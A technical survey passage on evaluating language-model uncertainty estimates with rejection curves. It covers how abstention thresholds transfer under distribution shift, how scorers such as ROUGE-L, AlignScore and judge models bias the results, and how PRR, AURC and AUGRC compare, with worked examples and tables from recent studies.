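In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) examined how much the choice of calibration data matters for 19 uncertainty scores. They set each threshold to catch a given share of the model's wrong answers on 500 calibration questions, then tested it on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. They tried targets from 0 to 100% and averaged the gap between the target and the share caught.

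The table gives this gap in percentage points for the language model Llama-3-8B. NaturalQA contains factual questions from another source, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Uncertainty score | Threshold from TriviaQA | From NaturalQA | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS (word probabilities weighted by importance) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Semantic entropy (variety of meanings in repeated answers) | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
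| Average log-probability of the words | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| P(True) (the model's judgement of its own answer) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Attention score (computed inside the network) | 2.7 | 2.7 | 26.1 |

The attention score had the smallest gap of all 19 scores when the calibration data matched the test data, but the third-largest when the threshold was chosen on mathematics problems, so an in-domain check would not have revealed this weakness.

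Changing datasets did not always widen the gap between the intended and actual share of mistakes caught. For GPT-4o-mini, 10 of the 16 scores tested had a smaller gap with thresholds from NaturalQA than with thresholds from TriviaQA itself. The gap doesn't account for correct answers, so a threshold could catch the intended share of mistakes while rejecting most of the correct answers. It is also an absolute difference, so a gap of 10 points could mean that the system caught either more or fewer mistakes than planned.

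### Equal curves, unequal thresholds

Two scores can have nearly the same area under the curve and still differ greatly in how well their thresholds transfer. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used language models to choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story. They compared two uncertainty scores. One used only the highest probability. The other came from a small model trained to predict errors, which also used the number of options and the margin between the top two. They set thresholds for a target risk of 10% on in-domain data and two shifted datasets, with a statistical test like the one Geifman and El-Yaniv use. They then applied the thresholds to nine other shifted test sets, with three training runs each.

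| Language model and score | AURC | Realised coverage | Realised risk | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, highest probability | 0.229 | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained score | 0.228 | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, highest probability | 0.090 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained score | 0.096 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

For the smaller model, the areas are almost identical, but the threshold on the highest probability missed the target three times as often. Saeed and colleagues suggest this is because the number of options varied widely between tasks, with as many as 77 in one test set. The number of options hardly affects the ranking within a single task, so the curves do not show the problem.

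With a stricter error target of 5%, thresholds set on in-domain data alone rejected almost all questions, mainly because there was too little calibration data. With 60 to 350 accepted calibration cases, the observed error rate had to be below about 2% to 3% to pass the test, and usually no threshold met that limit. The full version of the method never exceeded the 5% target on the shifted sets, but it answered none of the shifted questions with the smaller model and 1.4% of them with the larger one.

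A curve drawn on shifted data can still show when no threshold would work. On two of the shifted sets, 30% to 60% of the answers in the smaller model's most confident 5% were wrong, so it could not have answered a useful share of the questions at a risk of 10%.

### When a threshold holds, and when it can be reset

Some thresholds do transfer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about videos from 18 frames and then from 6. At almost the same threshold, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but realised risk only moved from 9.4% to 9.3%, because the uncertainty scores had risen by about enough to keep it steady. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers also kept the risk broadly near its targets on another.

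If the ranking still holds after a shift but the threshold no longer works, a small labelled sample from the new conditions may be enough to reset the threshold. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports a score that still separated answerable from unanswerable questions on new datasets, although the best threshold varied. Resetting the threshold for each dataset improved results by 2.7% to 23.7%.

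A threshold can also fail without any change in the outside world. *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of cough detection, chose a threshold on validation data. The F1 score at that threshold was 82.0% on the validation data but 34.3% on the test data. The rejection score measured distance from a set of reference recordings taken from the validation data, so the validation distances were too small. An evaluator can avoid this by setting the threshold on cases not used to build the rejection score.

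Referrals can cause a shift too. Piatrashyn and colleagues set their threshold on household tasks that the small language model had carried out alone. Once the larger model took over some steps, the small model faced different situations and its later scores changed. This changed the number of referrals only slightly, and they suggest updating the threshold during a trial run with referrals switched on.

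### What to plot beside the curve

An evaluator can test a threshold by choosing it on in-domain validation data, applying it unchanged to every test set, and measuring the realised coverage and risk on each. *SIEVES* (2026), a paper on questions about images, includes a test of this kind on five datasets, because AURC does not show whether a threshold will transfer. It concludes that its scores transferred in many settings, but that this did not establish control of risk on shifted data.

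A threshold corresponds to a point on each dataset's risk-coverage curve, so the evaluator can mark where it falls on the familiar and shifted curves. If the point has moved but the curve is unchanged, the scores have shifted and a new threshold would restore the old performance. If the curve has risen, the operator must accept lower coverage or higher risk. In *CHASE* (2026), thresholds meant to retain 80% of cases failed to do so under conditions absent from training, so the paper reports the achieved coverage and risk alongside the full curves.

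Evaluators should report separate points for in-domain and shifted data, even if they also pool them. In the question-answering mixtures, overall accuracy was about 80%, but the separate risks were 8% and 42%. Evaluators should also report the number of accepted cases next to each risk. In the ten-prediction example, the system made no mistakes on the two cases it accepted after the rise of 0.3, but a true risk as high as 78% would still be consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

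Repeating the test on several splits of the data also helps, because staffing depends on the coverage actually achieved. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) set its thresholds so that about 80% of cases would pass an uncertainty check, and also referred cases of intermediate probability. Across five test splits, the share of cases that radiologists had to review ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%.

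## How are rejection curves used to judge language models?

Language models usually write free text, so an evaluator has to measure how good each answer is before drawing a rejection curve. A classifier's label can simply be checked against the correct one, but a language model could correctly answer the same question with a year, a full date or a whole paragraph. Evaluators therefore use a scorer, a program that typically compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it a quality score. The rest of the procedure stays the same, but any faults in the scorer will affect the curve.

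### Turning text into a quality score

The simplest scorers compare the words in the answer and the reference. Exact match requires the two to be identical, while ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. These scorers take little compute, but they give low scores to correct answers that use different words. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the texts instead. AlignScore uses a model trained to estimate whether one text supports another. A judge model is a second language model that classifies the answer as right or wrong, given the question and the reference.

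The choice of quality measure usually depends on the task. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses accuracy for multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, a trained scorer called COMET for translation, and AlignScore for everything else. The paper uses AlignScore to compare each summary with the original document, so a summary could score well by being factual even if it leaves out the main point.

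### From a question to a PRR

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, asked language models questions such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The language model GPT-5 compared each answer with the accepted ones and marked it 1 or 0. One uncertainty score was minus the logarithm of the sequence probability, which is the product of the probabilities the answering model gave to each piece of its answer. Less probable answers therefore got higher scores.

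Suppose a model answers this question and three others as follows.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Uncertainty score | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Second question | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 |
| "Royalists" | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Fourth question | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 |

The four answers have an average mark of 0.5. The average rises to 0.67 when the evaluator rejects the most uncertain answer, falls back to 0.5 after the second rejection and reaches 1 after the third. The mean of these four values is 0.667. A random ranking would average 0.5 and an ideal one 0.792, so the PRR is (0.667 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or 0.57. Goloburda and colleagues also stop at a rejection rate of 75%.

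The ranking is imperfect because the English Civil War question has two right answers. The model split its probability equally between them, so its correct answer looked more doubtful than a wrong answer to another question. If the model had given "Royalists" a probability of 0.8, the PRR would be 1.

### LM-Polygraph and the rejection-accuracy area

Goloburda and colleagues used LM-Polygraph, a software library that also underlies a widely used benchmark. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, because researchers were testing uncertainty scores in incompatible ways. It includes about 30 scores and eleven tasks, which cover question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking of individual claims in four languages.

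Some of the uncertainty scores use the probabilities of the model's words, and others measure how much several answers to the same question differ. A third group measures distance from training examples, and a fourth uses the confidence the model states when asked. Only some of these scores work with commercial services that return text without probabilities.

The benchmark also tests calibration, which rejection curves do not measure. One method groups already scored answers by uncertainty and uses each group's average quality as the confidence for new answers in the same uncertainty range. Users then see an expected quality instead of a raw uncertainty score such as 1.61.

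In their 2024 *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues summarized the rejection curve with the area under the rejection-accuracy curve instead of PRR. This area averages the accuracy of the retained answers over different rejection rates, so higher is better. To compute semantic entropy, they sampled several answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the probability was spread across the groups.

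For right-or-wrong answers, this area equals one minus AURC if both use the same retention fractions. In the four-answer example, it is 0.667. Like AURC, it depends on both accuracy and ranking quality. On a large test set, a model with 90% accuracy and useless uncertainty scores has almost the same area (0.90) as a model with 60% accuracy and an ideal ranking (0.91).

### When the scorer and the uncertainty score share a bias

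Random scoring errors make a comparison noisier but do not systematically favour any uncertainty score. Errors that depend on the same feature as an uncertainty score are more serious, because they can make that score look better than it is. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed this for answer length in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Each extra word lowers an answer's sequence probability, so long answers tend to look uncertain. The usual version of ROUGE-L also penalises long answers when the reference is short. It may therefore mark a long correct answer as wrong, which makes the answer's high uncertainty look justified.

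For example, suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 70 of each are right. Length doesn't predict errors here, so as an uncertainty score it should have a failure AUROC of 0.5. But if the scorer marks half of the correct long answers as wrong, it counts 30 short answers and 65 long ones as errors, and the AUROC of length rises to 0.675. This corresponds to a PRR of 0.35 if rejected cases count as correct.

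Santilli and colleagues tested seven scorers with eight uncertainty scores, four models and four question-answering datasets. The ranking of the uncertainty scores changed with the scorer. Answer length alone was competitive with the other uncertainty scores under scorers based on word overlap or numerical representations, but came last under judge models and AlignScore. Four people marked each of 450 answers, and judge models and AlignScore agreed most closely with their marks.

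These experiments used AUROC, so their results also depended on the cut-off between right and wrong answers. For ROUGE-L, agreement with people depended strongly on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied between tasks. PRR needs no cut-off, but the length bias remains because long answers still get lower scores.

Santilli and colleagues recommend using judge models after checking their judgments against people's on each new task. They also warn that if the same language model judges the answers and supplies the uncertainty scores, its errors could inflate the result. They compared judge models with people only on questions with short, well-defined answers, so the comparison is weaker support for using judges on summaries or translations.

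Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, cite this work to support using AlignScore for short answers, but they find that results still depend on the scorer. They trained small networks to predict the quality of a language model's answers from its internal activations. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with long answers, a predictor trained on AlignScore values had a PRR of 0.39 when AlignScore also scored the test answers. A predictor trained on a judge model's verdicts had a PRR of −0.08 on the same test. They got better results when a judge supplied both the training signal and the test scores. A predictor can thus learn to predict a particular scorer's scores, which may not reflect whether the answer is right.

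### Current results for short answers

Fadeeva and colleagues compared uncertainty scores on six question-answering datasets, with up to 2,000 questions each. The next table gives average PRRs for sequence probability and for a disagreement score, which measures how much the model's answer differs in meaning from ten alternatives. The alternatives come from either random sampling or beam search, which looks for the most probable distinct answers.

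| Model | Sequence probability | Disagreement, random sampling | Disagreement, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.344 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 0.292 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.289 | 0.327 | 0.355 |

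Disagreement beat sequence probability on five of the six models. Beam search improved the disagreement measure on all six, though by only 0.001 on one. Random sampling often repeats short answers, and 30% to 50% of the samples for the shortest answers were duplicates. Beam search had no advantage for answers of about seven or more tokens (words or parts of words).

AlignScore, which marked the answers, may also share a bias with the model behind the disagreement score, which was trained to decide whether one sentence implies another. If both models misjudge the same kinds of sentence, the disagreement scores will look better than they are. Repeating the comparison with human marks on a sample of answers would test this.

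Percentage improvements in PRR can also be misleadingly large. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which several language models pass messages to one another, and adds the uncertainty of earlier messages to that of later ones. It reports average gains of 6.1% in AUROC but 47.6% in PRR. Much of this difference comes from the scales, since a useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 but a PRR of 0. In one test, AUROC rose from 0.605 to 0.625, a gain of 3%, while PRR rose from 0.224 to 0.257, a gain of 15%.

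### Questions with several answers, or none

Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions to test how uncertainty scores handle different sources of uncertainty. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several acceptable answers, and one lacks information needed to answer it. They tested 16 scores on five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. The table gives average PRRs for five of the scores.

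| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density (probability and meaning combined) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
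| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |

All 16 scores did worse in the three harder settings. Semantic density fell from first place on single-answer questions to tenth on the full mixture. Testing only on questions with one right answer could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong score for a system that receives all three kinds.

The two added types of question cause opposite errors. When a question has several right answers, a model spreads its probability among them and its samples differ, so correct answers look uncertain. When a question is ambiguous, models usually answer one interpretation consistently, so they look confident.

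The drop is easier to interpret for questions with several answers, because the models were about as accurate on these as on single-answer questions. For ambiguous questions, the judge accepted only a request for clarification, which the models almost never made. Nearly half of the cases in the mixture with single-answer questions were therefore certain to count as errors. This version of PRR leaves out rejected cases, so some of the drop for ambiguous questions could come from the measure.

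Goloburda and colleagues report PRR but not AUGRC, and their averages hide large differences between models. On single-answer questions, stated confidence had a PRR of 0.855 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### When PRR and AUGRC disagree

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports PRR and AUGRC side by side for models that answer questions about images. It compares direct answers with answers given after the model had written out its reasoning. The next table shows how the results for sequence probability changed with reasoning. The first four rows compare Qwen3-VL-8B with and without a request to reason, and the last row compares that model with a version trained to reason.

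| Test | Accuracy (%) | AUGRC (lower is better) | PRR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cat and dog) | 79.3 → 76.2 | 0.056 → 0.110 | 0.710 → 0.231 |
| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 55.9 → 52.1 | 0.167 → 0.208 | 0.525 → 0.241 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions) | 38.1 → 46.0 | 0.264 → 0.256 | 0.450 → 0.123 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 63.6 → 70.4 | 0.143 → 0.126 | 0.432 → 0.219 |
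| MathVista, version trained to reason | 63.6 → 80.3 | 0.143 → 0.104 | 0.432 → 0.011 |

Both measures got worse on the first two datasets, where reasoning lowered accuracy. In the last three rows, where reasoning raised accuracy, AUGRC improved but PRR fell.

The formula for AUGRC explains the disagreement. On MathVista, it implies a failure AUROC of 0.67 for the version without reasoning and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for the version trained to reason. If the ranking had stayed as good, the gain in accuracy would have lowered AUGRC to 0.072 instead of 0.104. The reasoning version lets fewer mistakes through on average, but its sequence probabilities no longer help find those that remain. A user who wants to keep only a small share of very reliable answers might do better with the less accurate version.

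The two measures can also give different comparisons of uncertainty scores from one model. On OK-VQA without reasoning, sequence probability and agreement among ten sampled answers both had an AUGRC of 0.167, but their PRRs were 0.525 and 0.436. Agreement takes few distinct values, so many questions probably tied for most certain. This version of PRR gives more weight than AUGRC to the order of those questions.

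Welch and colleagues argue that reasoning makes sequence probability a worse uncertainty estimate because the answer is already determined by the time the model writes the final line, and so is highly probable whether or not it is right. To test this, they took the OK-VQA cases in which the answer appeared in the reasoning, masked those mentions and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. PRR rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. AUGRC also improved, falling from 0.196 to 0.161. The two measures agree here because accuracy was fixed.

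Agreement among ten sampled answers performed much better on MathVista, where its PRR rose from 0.345 to 0.684 when the model reasoned and to 0.767 for the version trained to reason. Welch and colleagues recommend it for reasoning models, although it requires ten generations per question. However, its PRR on the pet photographs fell from 0.525 to 0.264.

### What counts as a shift?

Evaluators usually cannot tell which test questions are shifted for a language model, because developers seldom publish the training data. A new benchmark may contain questions that were in that data, while a familiar type of question may concern a subject that rarely appeared in it. Separate curves for two datasets still show whether ranking quality differs between them, but the difference could come from unfamiliarity, difficulty or answer length.

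The evaluator of a trained uncertainty predictor knows its training data, and so can define a shift relative to that data. Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 such predictors, each on 1,800 examples, and moved the training data progressively further from the test data. The table gives average PRRs for Llama-3.1-8B on three short-answer datasets.

| Uncertainty score | Same dataset | Mixed tasks, test dataset left out | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
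|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor using middle-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Predictor using attention patterns | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Distance from training data, combined with sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Sequence probability needs no training examples, so its result is the same in every column. The two predictors beat it when they had trained on the same dataset, but not in any other setting. The combined score still beat it on the mildest shift but did worse than chance in the next column. An evaluator who tested only the mildest shift would have concluded that the combined score was robust.

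The choice of layer mattered much more after a shift. Averaged over two language models and three datasets, predictors that used the middle layer had a PRR of 0.58 on familiar data, compared with 0.52 for the last layer. For predictors trained on a different task, the values were 0.25 and −0.05. Predictors trained directly on each new dataset worked well, so the activations still contained information about errors, but their relationship to quality had changed.

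The drop in PRR also depends partly on the scorer. When the middle-layer predictor moved to several datasets from a different task, its PRR fell from 0.63 to 0.35 under AlignScore, but only from 0.68 to 0.48 under a judge model.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) reported more encouraging results for attention-based predictors tested on Mistral 7B. The predictors were trained on claims from biographies, but they also found errors in texts on other subjects and in other languages. The studies may be compatible, because Stacey and colleagues found that the same type of predictor transferred poorly between tasks, and moving from claims about people to claims about cities changes only the subject.

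Even a change of subject can make rankings unreliable. In *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), predictors trained on different sources sometimes ranked the same test data in nearly opposite orders. Some of the paper's test sets also contain very few errors. For example, 95.45% of the 637 claims that the model Gemma made about books were correct, so any measure of ranking on that set depends on about 29 mistakes.

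Stacey and colleagues propose a combined score that shifts weight from the trained predictor to sequence probability as a question looks less like the predictor's training data. On short answers from Llama, the combined score had a PRR of 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 on the mildest shift and 0.57 on the other three shifts. It did not solve the problem for long answers, where sequence probability itself ranked errors no better than chance under AlignScore. The combined score also uses each answer's rank within the whole test set, so a system that receives questions one at a time would need another way to put the two scores on a common scale.
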